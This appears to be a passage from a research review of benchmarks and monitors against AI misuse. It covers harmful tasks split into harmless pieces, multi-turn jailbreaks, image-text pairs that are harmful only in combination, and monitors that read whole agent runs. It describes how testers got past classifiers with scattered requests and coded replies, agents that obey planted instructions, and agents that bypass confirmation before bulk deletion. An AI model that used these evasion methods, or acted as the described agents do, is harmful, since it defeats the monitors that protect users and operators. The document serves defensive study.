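The two newest closed models completed fewer split tasks than their smaller relatives. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, which they saw when they read the runs. But the table suggests that refusals also contributed, so the newer models seem to keep some of their caution when a task is split. Claude Opus 5's completion rate on split tasks was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's and its refusal rate was 8 points higher, so refusals account for about a third of the difference. They account for more than half of the difference between GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5-mini.

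### How much of that is uplift

DecompBench includes a weak-model control, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. The control refused none of the 253 whole tasks but completed none of them, and it passed only 5.9% of the individual checks. Its score of zero is a legitimate baseline because it reflects a lack of ability, unlike GPT-5's 1.3% on the biology questions. The closed agents gave an uplift of 43 to 68 points over this baseline.

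The baseline is low, though, and the experiment lacks a control that Jones and colleagues had. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the small Llama model only the whole tasks, never the subtasks, so the gain may come partly from the steps being easier. The results for Qwen3-Coder-30B hint at this. It refused few tasks, and it completed about 21% of those it didn't refuse when they came whole and 33% when they were split.

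A better-equipped attacker would gain much less from the closed agents. GLM-5.3, an open model that anyone with enough hardware can run privately, completed 53% of the split tasks, more than Claude Opus 5 and about as many as GPT-5.6-sol. For someone who already has GLM-5.3, those two agents add nothing on this benchmark, while GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 add about 15 points.

The tasks also favour splitting, because Kothamasu and colleagues designed them to divide into harmless pieces. They argue that tasks from older benchmarks often don't. They also ran three of their agents on an older benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, which adapts existing harmful tasks into sequences of requests. There, splitting cut Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals from 54.5% to 19.5% and raised its completions from 31.8% to 44.7%, a much smaller change than on DecompBench. The larger changes on DecompBench apply to schemes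 that divide cleanly, and nobody has measured how much real misuse divides that way.

Nearly half of DecompBench consists of audit tampering and financial crime, and the attacker directs an agent that can already reach the company's systems. Such an attacker is more like a dishonest employee or someone with stolen access than a stranger with a chatbot account. The company also has evidence that the model's provider may lack, because the pieces all act on the same databases and files, whose logs can link them even when each conversation starts blank. Because all 253 tasks are harmful, the benchmark can't measure whether an agent that refused more of the pieces would also refuse honest employees doing similar work.

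### Persistence within one conversation

A large set of tests from the network company Cisco is not evidence about splitting, though it is easily mistaken for it. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models against single prompts and against conversations in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. Single prompts succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 7.9% and 88.3%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the success rate was 2.7% with single prompts and 24.7% with multi-turn attacks.

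Splitting was one of five strategies in the multi-turn tests. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), the others were role-play, ambiguous context, rewording a refused request and gradual escalation. Average success ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play, with splitting somewhere between. The overall figures therefore mostly measure how well a model keeps refusing a persistent user. More turns didn't always help the attacker. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted the conversations better than the single prompts, in one case by 35 points. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the number of turns may not fully explain why a model did better or worse in conversations.

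These are attack success rates with no weak model for comparison, so they don't measure uplift. Some of the single prompts are requests for profanity, which gives the attacker no new ability. The setting is also easier for a defender than DecompBench, because each attack stays inside one conversation, where the model and any monitor can read all the earlier turns. Switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. Such reasoning can use everything the user has said so far, but an agent in DecompBench never has that full history.

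## Experiments on intent split across images, text and sound

A photo and the question typed beneath it usually reach an AI system in one message, so the monitor doesn't need stored records to connect them, as it would with a task spread over several accounts. It only has to interpret them together, but experiments show that models and monitors often fail to do this.

### Why two verdicts of "safe" are not enough

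Suppose a service has one filter for images and another for text, and each is always right about its own half of the message. Four combinations are possible:

| | Text harmless by itself | Text harmful by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Image harmless by itself | Depends on the pair. A view from a rooftop is fine with a question about the skyline, but not with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. | Unsafe. The text filter catches it. |
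| Image harmful by itself | Depends on the pair. A photo of a wartime killing is fine with a question about its date, but not with a request for a poem in praise of these men. | Unsafe. Both filters catch it. |

The text filter is enough for the right-hand column. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) found in *VLSU*, the source of the rooftop example, that clearly unsafe text always makes the pair unsafe. In the left-hand column, the filters' separate results don't show whether the pair is safe. Both filters correctly pass their half of the rooftop message, and a rule that blocked every harmful image would turn away a history student. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) also sorts its unsafe questions about images into four similar groups, including one for harmless images and texts that are harmful in combination.

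The service could keep its filters separate but add their scores instead of relying on two verdicts, which is sometimes enough. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo of spoiled food, which is dangerous when paired with a question about how to serve the food but harmless with a request to describe it. One filter can score how hazardous the scene is and the other whether the user wants to act, and the dangerous pair will have the highest total.

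Adding separate scores for the image and the question fails when one question is safe with the first image and dangerous with the second, while another question is the reverse. At a red light, driving on is dangerous and stopping is safe. At a green light with traffic close behind, stopping is dangerous and driving on is safe. If the red and green light images score $r$ and $g$, and the questions about driving on and stopping score $d$ and $s$, the dangerous pairs total $(r+d)+(g+s)$ and the safe pairs total $(r+s)+(g+d)$. These totals are equal, so no choice of scores can place both dangerous pairs above both safe ones, and the monitor has to work out what each question means for each image.

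### Benchmarks made of harmless parts

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark of 269 image-text pairs in nine areas such as self-harm, privacy and crime. People wrote 167 of the pairs, and GPT-4o drafted the other 102. Such pairs are hard to produce automatically. GPT-4o wrote 1,019 questions from 2,000 images, but about nine in ten failed an automated check or human review.

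To confirm that the parts were harmless, the researchers ran the pairs through the safety filters supplied with GPT-4V and Gemini, which rated about 95% and 96% of them safe. Those filters would therefore have stopped few of these requests. People then judged how 15 models responded to the 167 human-written pairs. GPT-4V did best, responding safely 53% of the time, and 13 of the models were below 50%.

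A model might fail such a test because the danger is subtle rather than because it is split between an image and text. *MSTS* (2025), a set of 400 prompts covering 40 kinds of hazard, checks for this by also testing two models on text-only versions of the same prompts. The models misunderstood the image versions more often and answered them unsafely more often, so moving part of the meaning into a picture itself made the task harder.

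Apple's VLSU benchmark, by Palaskar and colleagues, is much larger. It has 8,187 image-text pairs, each built on a different real photo. Three annotators rated the image alone, the text alone and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline pairs touch on a harmful subject without harmful intent, as a chemistry student's question might. Of the 27 possible combinations of ratings, 17 occurred.

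The researchers tested 17 models, the newest of them GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For five models, they reported accuracy for each combination of image, text and pair labels. Accuracy was about 90% when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but fell to between 20% and 55% when a harmless image and harmless text made an unsafe pair. Guessing among the three labels would give 33%. Over the whole set, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly labelled about 81% of texts, 72% of images and 65% of pairs, while GPT-4o correctly labelled about 79%, 72% and 51%.

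In 34% of the cases where a model misjudged an image-text pair, it had rated both the image and the text correctly. Palaskar and colleagues see this as evidence that models can't reason about combinations. But in the other two-thirds, the model had misjudged the image, the text or both, so improving how models judge each one separately might also help a good deal. Instructing models to assess the image, then the text, then the pair helped GPT-4o but made almost no difference to the stronger Gemini models.

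Instructions can also make a model more cautious without improving its judgement. When told to prioritise harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 refused 91% of unsafe pairs but also 62% of borderline ones, which it should have answered. When told to be helpful, it refused 54% of the unsafe pairs and 10% of the borderline ones.

### Tests that one modality can solve

Several high scores on older benchmarks are weaker evidence of a model's ability than they seem. In Apple's tests, the open model GLM-4.1V-9B correctly labelled 99.5% of MSTS prompts, but all of them are unsafe, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. On VLSU, where a third of the pairs are unsafe, GLM's F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 52%. Flagging everything would give about 49%.

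Adding harmless examples doesn't fix this if some feature of the image or the text alone predicts the labels. *VLSBench* (2024) found that models could solve earlier benchmarks by refusing based on the text alone, and introduced about 2,200 image-text pairs with neutral text. But many of the images are plainly harmful, so an image filter could catch them.

Zhang and colleagues audited five public benchmarks and found that images alone predicted the labels in all of them. On VSCBench and MSSBench, classifiers that never read the question reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.90 on photos they hadn't seen. On the other three, simple colour statistics gave an AUC of 0.89, 0.99 and 1.00. When the researchers split MSSBench into training and test data by question, many photos appeared in both, and image file size was enough to recover every test label. Pairing each photo with both a harmful and a harmless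 question removes the image clue, but the text alone then predicts the label: a classifier given a plain grey picture instead of the photo had an AUC of 0.96.

To block both shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues built 600 groups of four pairs. Each group crosses a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to describe the scene and a request to act, as in the spoiled food example. Only the hazardous scene paired with the request to act is unsafe. A rule that uses only the image gives that pair the same score as one safe pair and can rank it above the other two. Its AUC can therefore be as high as $(1+1+\tfrac12)/3$, or 0.83, even though it never considers the image and text together. The researchers instead counted how often a detector ranked the unsafe pair first. A single-modality rule can do this in at most half the groups.

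Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, did so in 96% and 93% of groups. When the models processed the image and text separately and the classifiers received both results, the classifiers still succeeded in 93% and 86% of groups. This is expected, since adding two scores can solve the test. The models' internal states contain the information needed, but the experiment doesn't show that the models combine it.

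*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses pairs closer to the traffic light example. In one pair, the question "Can I cross now?" accompanies two images that differ only in a small region, such as the colour of the light, and this difference reverses the correct verdict. A separate question about the changed detail helps distinguish a model that didn't notice the red light from one that noticed it and still gave the wrong verdict. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes text-only versions of its test cases and also tests whether models reject harmless combinations.

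### How joint detectors work

The most direct design is a guard model that takes in the whole message. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes one that accepts a written policy and any mix of text, images, video and audio. It returns a verdict, the policy categories the message violates, and an explanation that a human reviewer can check. Because one model processes all the parts, it can in principle relate the bottles in a photo to the word "together" in the question.

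A separate guard adds delay, so Zhang and colleagues also tried attaching a small classifier to the internal states that the main model already computes. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the classifier took 0.23 milliseconds per request, compared with 96 for a second pass through the model with safety instructions. With thresholds set to flag about 5% of harmless cases, the classifier caught 41% and 30% of unsafe cases on two benchmarks when the photos were new, fewer than the 53% and 56% that the second pass caught. A classifier trained on one benchmark was close to useless on the other, with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.67 across the two models tested.

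Another approach is to turn everything into text. A captioning model describes the image, speech recognition transcribes the sound, and an ordinary text guard reads the result together with the user's question. This reuses existing text guards, but the captioning model has to select details without any information about which ones will matter. A caption such as "two cleaning products on a shelf" would omit the danger in the bleach photo.

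Transcripts also lose information, so *AudioGuard* (2026) pairs a text guard for the transcript with a detector that picks up sounds such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice, gunfire or screams in the raw audio. A final stage combines the two sets of scores under rules that depend on the service. For instance, a voice-cloning company might allow celebrity voices and investment advice separately but want to block investment advice in a celebrity's voice.

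### SelfGuard: learning from normal pairs

Detectors can also learn what normal messages look like and flag departures from them, so researchers don't need to collect harmful examples. In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector on 239 harmless image-text pairs. CLIP, an existing network, converts each image and text into numbers. The training program then alters the harmless pairs in three ways: breaking the match between image and text, for example by swapping questions between photos; inserting concepts from a list of harmful subjects; and adding wording typical of manipulative prompts. The detector learns a score for each kind of alteration and uses a weighted sum of the three to decide whether to raise an alarm.

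The researchers tested SelfGuard on harmful pairs from three public collections of jailbreaks and harmless pairs from MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills. MM-Vet had also supplied the training pairs, so they kept 218 harmless pairs out of training for the test. SelfGuard's AUC was about 0.98 on all three jailbreak collections. On SIUO it was 0.85, compared with 0.66 for the next-best detector. JailDAM, an earlier detector, scored about 0.95 on the same jailbreaks but only 0.59 on SIUO.

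The design may explain the drop. Jailbreak images often contain harmful words drawn as pictures or have little to do with the accompanying text. A photo of bleach and toilet cleaner fits a question about using them together, so a detector that looks for mismatches would find none. This explanation is untested, because Jing and colleagues report the contribution of each of the three scores only for the jailbreak collections.

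When harmful and harmless pairs come from different collections, a detector could also learn to recognise the collection, a shortcut of the kind Zhang and colleagues found. Jing and colleagues checked for this in one setting by rendering harmful and harmless requests as pictures of text with the same fonts and distortions. SelfGuard still separated them almost perfectly. They don't report a similar check for SIUO. That check would need harmless questions about the same photos.

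SelfGuard's false alarm rate depends heavily on the kind of harmless request. It flagged 4% of harmless pairs whose image and text matched only loosely, 7% of harmless role-play requests and 18% of harmless questions that contained alarming words. On a set of longer, more complex and template-like requests, it flagged 20% of the harmless requests and caught 99% of the harmful ones.

SelfGuard's results also depend on its threshold. At 0.45, it had a recall of 92%, and 94% of its alarms were correct. At 0.50, recall fell to 69%, and 99% of alarms were correct. The percentages exactly fit a test set of 218 harmful and 218 harmless pairs. If that was the test set, false alarms fell from 12 to 2. A service with 10,000 harmless messages a day would then get about 550 false alarms a day at the lower threshold and 90 at the higher one, if its users' messages resembled the test set.

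### Guards for sound and video

Research on attacks has concentrated on images and video. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), tabulates 65 works, of which 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. The authors point out that threats can come from how a model combines its inputs as well as from weaknesses in how it handles each one.

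*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested general models and dedicated guards on about 184,000 messages from 37 sources, covering text, images, audio and video. Average recall on SIUO was only 39% across 15 of these models and guards. The table shows five of them, including a guard from *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) that handles all four modalities. The last column covers harmless images paired with wording common in jailbreaks.

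| Model or guard | SIUO pairs caught | Ordinary image questions wrongly flagged | Harmless images with suspicious wording wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 73% | 21% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 1% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 37% | 12% | 25% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 3% | 3% |

GuardReasoner-Omni caught the most SIUO pairs, but it flagged harmless images with suspicious wording just as often. OmniGuard rarely raised a false alarm but missed nearly everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model not specially trained as a guard, caught almost as many SIUO pairs as GuardReasoner-Omni and made far fewer mistakes on ordinary questions.

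Wang and colleagues also replaced harmful content with blank images, silence or filler text. The guard MultiGuard still flagged these empty messages 77% of the time on average, so its high recall elsewhere is weak evidence that it recognizes harmful content.

The guards did worst on video alone, with an average recall of 42%, compared with 86% to 90% for text, images or audio. Recall rose to 93% when video came with both text and sound. The harmful content in these messages may be obvious from one part, so the higher recall doesn't show that the guards were good at combining modalities. SIUO is the test in which the harm can't be detected from any single part.

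Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, studied requests to systems that generate video with sound. Their benchmark has 11,024 harmful requests covering every combination of two or more of text, image, audio and video. In 1,450 of them, every part is harmless by itself. They also trained a guard called PerceptGuard to score each part separately and then the whole. If harmless parts make a harmful whole, the training penalty is

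$$\max\{0,\;0.2+\max_i r_i-r_J\},$$

where $r_i$ is the risk score of part $i$ and $r_J$ that of the whole request. With an image scored 0.1, a text scored 0.3 and a whole scored 0.4, the penalty is 0.1, and it disappears once the whole reaches 0.5. A second penalty stops the whole from scoring much higher than its parts when everything is harmless. A third stops harmless material from hiding a harmful part. Two other guards had this weakness: when the researchers kept one harmful part fixed and added harmless ones, recall fell from 79% to 60% for Qwen3-Omni and from 73% to 56% for a smaller GuardReasoner-Omni.

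PerceptGuard caught 86% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 8.6% of 550 harmless ones, while GuardReasoner-Omni caught 72% and wrongly flagged 24%. The three penalties added about 5 percentage points to PerceptGuard's recall, and training it to write explanations and identify the type of attack added another 10.

Overall recall is a weak measure of how well a guard detects cross-modal harm, because only 13% of the requests consist entirely of harmless parts. The rest have at least one visibly harmful part, so a guard could score 87% by catching only those. PerceptGuard outperformed both of the other guards on the requests with only harmless parts, so its approach seems to help.

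Like the guards, AI judges sometimes missed harm that came from the picture and sound together. When Jiang and colleagues had three AI judges assess the generated videos, all three agreed on only 62%. The researchers instead used three human experts, who assessed all 32,592 outputs and agreed unanimously on 96%.

### Longer conversations and agents that read screens

Most of these experiments test a single message to a chatbot or a generator. *DailySafe* (2026) tests everyday help over several turns, where the model must judge what is safe from what the user has said and shown so far. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs first-person video with a question, as a wearer of smart glasses might. It checks whether the model can identify what the user intends to do, who or what would be harmed, and how, so a model that refuses for the wrong reason gets no credit for understanding.

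SIUO, VLSU, Omni-UBench and Multi2AV-Safety don't test agents that work from screenshots. Such an agent may do harm through a click instead of a reply. The image of a payment page and the word "Confirm" are both ordinary, but whether the click is safe depends on what the user asked for, perhaps many steps earlier, and on whether something on the screen has misled the agent. SelfGuard judges one fixed image-text pair at a time. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't model conversations or tool use, where harm may emerge gradually.

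## Tests of monitors that read a whole conversation or agent run

The simplest way to extend a monitor beyond single messages is to have it read each reply together with the prompt that produced it. Anthropic's earlier safeguard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used two classifiers, one for the prompt and one that read only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company's researchers moved away from that design.

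### Reading the reply in context

Testers had found two ways past the classifiers. They could scatter a harmful request through a long, otherwise harmless prompt, where the prompt classifier missed it, or get the model to reply in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that checked the reply without the prompt. Disguises like these make the model perform worse. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two of them. Because the drop varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance less.

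An exchange classifier replaced them. It judges the prompt, then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it, using the prompt as context. To compare designs, testers looked for strategies that would work across eight forbidden questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

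| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the old system's, but it is based on only two successes. If the two designs were equally strong, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the new one's favour about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer systems lowers that probability to about one in twenty, although the questions and the testers' rewards also changed between tests.

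### A cheap first stage

Reading everything in context took 50% more computation than the old system, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front. As in OpenAI's two-tier monitor, only the exchanges flagged by the first classifier go on to the larger one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so that stage can flag exchanges fairly freely.

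In the two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. The total was therefore about 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic ($\frac13+\frac1{10}$), and the first stage used most of it. For the production version, the researchers replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that adds almost no compute because it reads signals the guarded model already computes while writing its reply.

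The production version was tested for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Per million requests, the probe would have passed on about 55,000 for further checking, and the whole system would have refused about 500. The system used about one-fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier alone. The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier published system, but the table shows a much smaller gain over the researchers' own version of the old design, and slightly more refusals than either of the two versions before it.

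The probe has to classify a reply before it is finished, although its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful reply may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to rate those sentences as suspicious. The researchers gave most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, so that the probe could rate the opening harmless without a penalty. Agent monitors have the same problem over dozens of messages.

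### The unified benchmark

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to compare monitors on two threats, split tasks and planted instructions. It has about 6,200 traces.

The decomposition track starts from DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful agent tasks split into human-checked sequences of seemingly benign sub-tasks. The researchers took 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones. Google's open model Gemma 4 then wrote the agent's messages and invented the tool results. The researchers also made a harder version of each harmful trace by mixing in unrelated harmless requests.

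The injection track uses recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, each cut off once a tool result had delivered the planted instruction. Gemma then continued each run in up to three ways: obeying the instruction and also finishing the user's task, obeying it and abandoning the task, or ignoring it and finishing the task. The first two kinds are harmful (1,881 traces). The third kind serves as the harmless controls (947 traces), which therefore also contain planted instructions.

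The remaining 1,644 traces are "refusal twins". Each copies a harmful decomposition trace up to some point and then ends with the agent refusing to continue.

The researchers ran 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 used general models under different instructions and three used guard models. Four of the 14 cover the main choices. Three of these appeared earlier: a single-message monitor and two monitors that read the whole run so far, one judging requests and the other judging actions. The fourth, a quote-extracting monitor, uses two model calls. The first picks out at least five passages that bear on the agent's suspiciousness, and the second scores them, seeing only those quotes and the user's first message.

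| Monitor (run on Gemma 4) | AUC, split tasks | Recall, split tasks | AUC, planted instructions | Recall, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.90 | 78% | 0.92 | 82% |
| Request-judging | 0.96 | 96% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| Action-judging | 0.95 | 94% | 0.99 | 99.7% |
| Quote-extracting | 0.95 | 93% | 0.99 | 99.5% |

Recall here is at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

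A monitor that sees one message at a time can score 0.90 here because many of the pieces are harmful on their own, whereas the theory of split tasks predicts that local checks fail when every piece is harmless. The user's requests may look innocent, but the monitor reads the agent's actions, and all but 105 of the 1,164 harmful decomposition traces contain an action that is harmful in itself, such as breaking into an account. The benchmark therefore tests whether a monitor notices harmful steps in a long run more than whether it can assemble harmless fragments. Reading the history still helped, with the request-judging monitor beating the single-message one by 0.03 to 0.09 in AUC on all nine models tested with both.

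### Judging requests and judging actions

The request-judging monitor falls to 0.52 on planted instructions because hostile text raises its score whether or not the agent obeys. It gave 63% of the harmless controls the top score of 10, so any threshold that flags anything flags at least those controls.

The action-judging monitor uses the same text and the same underlying model, but the question is different: whether the agent has done anything suspicious. If an email tells the agent to forward a file and the agent carries on booking a meeting, it has done nothing suspicious. Changing the question raised AUC from 0.52 to 0.99 on Gemma and from 0.69 to 0.99 on Qwen3.6, while lowering it by less than 0.01 on split tasks.

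The contrast is this stark because the harmless runs used as controls also contained planted text. Without it, a monitor that reacts to such text would have looked much better. An operator may also want to know about failed attacks, but a monitor that can't tell an attempt from a success would interrupt every user who receives a hostile email, even when the agent handles it correctly. Other defences try to stop the agent from obeying planted text.

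Gemma's writing also made the harmful actions easy to recognise. To give each harmful injection trace a definite starting point, the researchers required the agent's first message after the planted text to name the attacker's target or say that it was following the embedded instruction. They made an exception for a few traces where the recorded agent had already begun to act on the instruction. They regenerated 426 traces that failed this check. A real agent might make the tool call without announcing it, and a monitor would then have to infer from the call alone that the user never asked for it.

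Asking the right question in the prompt improved the monitors more than step-by-step reasoning did. The researchers compared four prompts with and without reasoning. On Qwen3.6, reasoning made the monitors write 38 to 113 times as much text and slightly lowered AUC in every case. On Gemma, it raised AUC by 0.01 to 0.04 but produced 49 to 80 times as much text. Small models were also better at detecting split tasks than planted instructions. The researchers ran the action-judging monitor on Qwen3.5 models with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters. Its AUC on split tasks was 0.95 with the larger model and 0.90 with the smaller one. On planted instructions, it fell from 0.98 to 0.81.

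### The harm window

AUC and recall give a monitor credit for flagging a harmful run at any point, even at the first harmless search or after the damage is done. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window for each run. It opens at $E$, the agent's first commitment to an action that is harmful in itself. It closes at $O_{\text{exec}}$, the tool call that carries out the overall goal. The first flag $t^*$ is timely if

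$$E\le t^*\le O_{\text{exec}}.$$

In the phishing trace described earlier, the user wants a company's financial data and gets the agent to steal employees' passwords as a step toward getting it. The window runs from message 25 to message 68.

| First flag at message | What happens there | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent says it will look up the company's staff portal | Early |
| 14 | The agent drafts a phishing email | Early |
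| 24 | The user asks the agent to send it | Early |
| 25 | The agent commits to sending it | Timely |
| 51 | The agent logs in with a stolen password | Timely |
| 67 | The agent commits to mailing the financial data out | Timely |
| 68 | The agent makes the call that sends the data | Timely |
| 71 | The agent reports that the job is done | Late |

The window doesn't open with the draft at message 14, because an unsent draft harms nobody. That is defensible, but many security teams would welcome an alert then. The window also closes late. The phishing emails go out at message 32 and the agent collects the passwords soon afterwards, yet a flag at message 67 counts the same as one at message 25.

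This window is 44 messages long. The median is 10 for split tasks and 2 for planted instructions, which the agent acts on almost as soon as it reads them.

### Most mistimed flags are early

On split tasks, the timely share was 33% for the single-message monitor, 17% for the request-judging one, 43% for the action-judging one and 50% for the quote-extracting one. Recall was 78% for the single-message monitor and at least 93% for the others, so many of the runs the monitors caught did not count as timely.

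Those figures use whichever threshold gave the best timing on the test runs themselves, within the 10% limit on false positives. An operator has to choose a threshold beforehand. The researchers also tried that, setting thresholds on 58 harmless runs that they kept out of the test:

| Monitor (split tasks, threshold fixed beforehand) | Timely | Early | Late | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
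| Single-message | 33% | 44% | 1% | 22% |
| Request-judging | 4% | 89% | 1% | 6% |
| Action-judging | 21% | 74% | 1% | 4% |
| Quote-extracting | 38% | 52% | 2% | 8% |

The action-judging monitor loses half its timely flags and ends up with fewer than the monitor that sees one message at a time. It still had fewer on average when the researchers redrew the held-out runs 500 times, so the small sample doesn't fully explain the gap. Timing is sensitive to the threshold because lowering it makes a monitor raise flags earlier as well as more often.

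Much of the request-judging monitor's poor result comes from how timeliness was measured. The monitor scores every message, including the user's, and often flags a request just before the agent acts on it, as with message 24 in the phishing trace. Such flags counted as too early, though stopping the run one message sooner would have made little practical difference. When the researchers counted only the monitor's scores on the agent's messages, its best timely share rose from 17% to 41%.

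Other early flags are harder to classify. The researchers examined 21 of them from three monitors. Eighteen were for preparation that the labelling rules exclude, such as drafting a forged document or searching for a target's credentials. Two were for steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one was baseless. Opening the window four messages earlier raised the best timely share of each of the four monitors in the table by 14 to 27 percentage points.

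*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test of early flags. Its window for flagging risk opens at the first observable sign of risk and closes just before the step that would lead to irreversible harm. In one example, an agent is about to delete files in bulk. The window opens when the system reports that the files carry a "critical asset" tag, and the agent must be stopped before it bypasses the confirmation and deletes them. Preparation that already looks suspicious should fall inside such a window.

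Across 16 models and 1,139 simulated runs, an average of 46.6% of first interruptions came too early and 0.4% came too late. GPT-4o did best, interrupting at the right time and naming the right type of risk in 40.74% of runs. Some of the smaller models were reacting to alarming words, and largely lost the ability to anticipate harm when Sun and colleagues replaced those words with neutral terms. The agents in these runs are careless rather than malicious. Every run builds towards a hazard, so the results don't include a false-positive rate on ordinary work.

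### Runs in which the agent refuses

The refusal twins test whether a monitor avoids flagging runs in which the agent stops itself. In the simplest version, the agent declines at the first harmful step, so nothing it has done counts as harmful under the labels. The monitors that judge actions, including the single-message one, still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs on most models, well above the 10% limit.

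The preparation before the refusal, rather than the refusal itself, triggered almost all of these monitors' alarms, so the alarms have the same cause as the early flags on harmful runs. The request-judging monitor flagged 82% to 99% of the twins on nine of the ten models and typically rated the refusal message at 8 or 9 out of 10. A refusal that says the requests look like fraud is direct evidence for a monitor asked to judge intent.

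Whether these alarms are mistakes depends on how the operator uses them. Pramod and colleagues count them as false positives because flagging an agent that was about to refuse prevents nothing and takes up reviewers' time. But the user did ask for help with something harmful, and a provider that keeps evidence from other sessions might want to record the attempt, even though the alarm would be a poor reason to interrupt the conversation.

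### How far the benchmark can be trusted

Gemma wrote nearly all the agents' actions and simulated tool results, so a monitor might learn to detect patterns in Gemma's output instead of harm. Gemma also saw the final goal of each harmful decomposition while writing the agent's part, and sometimes acted on it before the user had asked. To test whether this made harmful traces easier to detect, the researchers regenerated 50 of them without showing Gemma the goal. The request-judging monitor's AUC over the first eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. That rules out one leak, but the harmless and harmful tool results could still differ in ways that real ones would not.

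The timing scores also depend on which message is labelled as the start of harm, a label that Claude Opus 5 set for the split tasks. A model from another company labelled 40 of the same traces and picked the same message in 27 of them. Most disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all, which more careful reading will not settle. Differences of a few points between monitors' timing scores therefore mean little, but the gap between high recall and poor timing is too large for the labels alone to explain.

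The results also call for caution because they allow a false positive rate of up to 10%. The researchers checked three monitors (single-message, request-judging and action-judging) on each of the two tracks, and with a 2% limit, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold. Anthropic's production classifiers refuse 0.05% of requests. The two rates measure different things, since one agent run can contain dozens of messages, but none of the monitors in the benchmark is close to a setting at which a company could let it block runs automatically.

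No adversary adapted to the monitors either. In a small trial, a model reworded the text of traces that a monitor had caught but left the harmful tool calls in place, and at most 5 in 40 then escaped detection. A real attacker can change the actions as well as the wording. Pramod and colleagues point to another benchmark, in which the attacks included the agent's own actions and a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor missed 20 of 40 attacks in all ten attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

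Monitors that reread the whole history also use a lot of compute. A monitor that rereads everything at each of the 72 messages in the phishing trace reads the equivalent of 2,628 messages, about 36 times as many as a monitor that reads each message once. Judging only the agent's messages reduces this considerably. A cascade like Anthropic's could also reduce it by reserving the full reading for runs that a lighter monitor flags, but the lighter monitor would have to detect something in runs whose individual steps look ordinary.

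### Guard models for agent runs

Companies that don't want to write their own monitoring instructions can use a ready-made guard model. On split tasks, the guard models in the unified benchmark did about as well as the single-message monitor, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93. On planted instructions, Llama Guard 4 fell to 0.80 and Qwen3Guard to 0.63. Their lists of forbidden content have no category for an agent that obeys an instruction its user never gave. Giving Llama Guard the benchmark's list of policies didn't help with planted instructions.

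Training on agent runs helps more. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes guard models trained to judge whole runs, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Its test set, ATBench, has 250 safe and 250 unsafe runs, averaging about nine turns. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the reported precision.

| Model | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
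|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 16% | 0% |
| PolyGuard | 88% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 53% | 30% |
| AgentDoG, based on Qwen3-4B | 96% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 18% |

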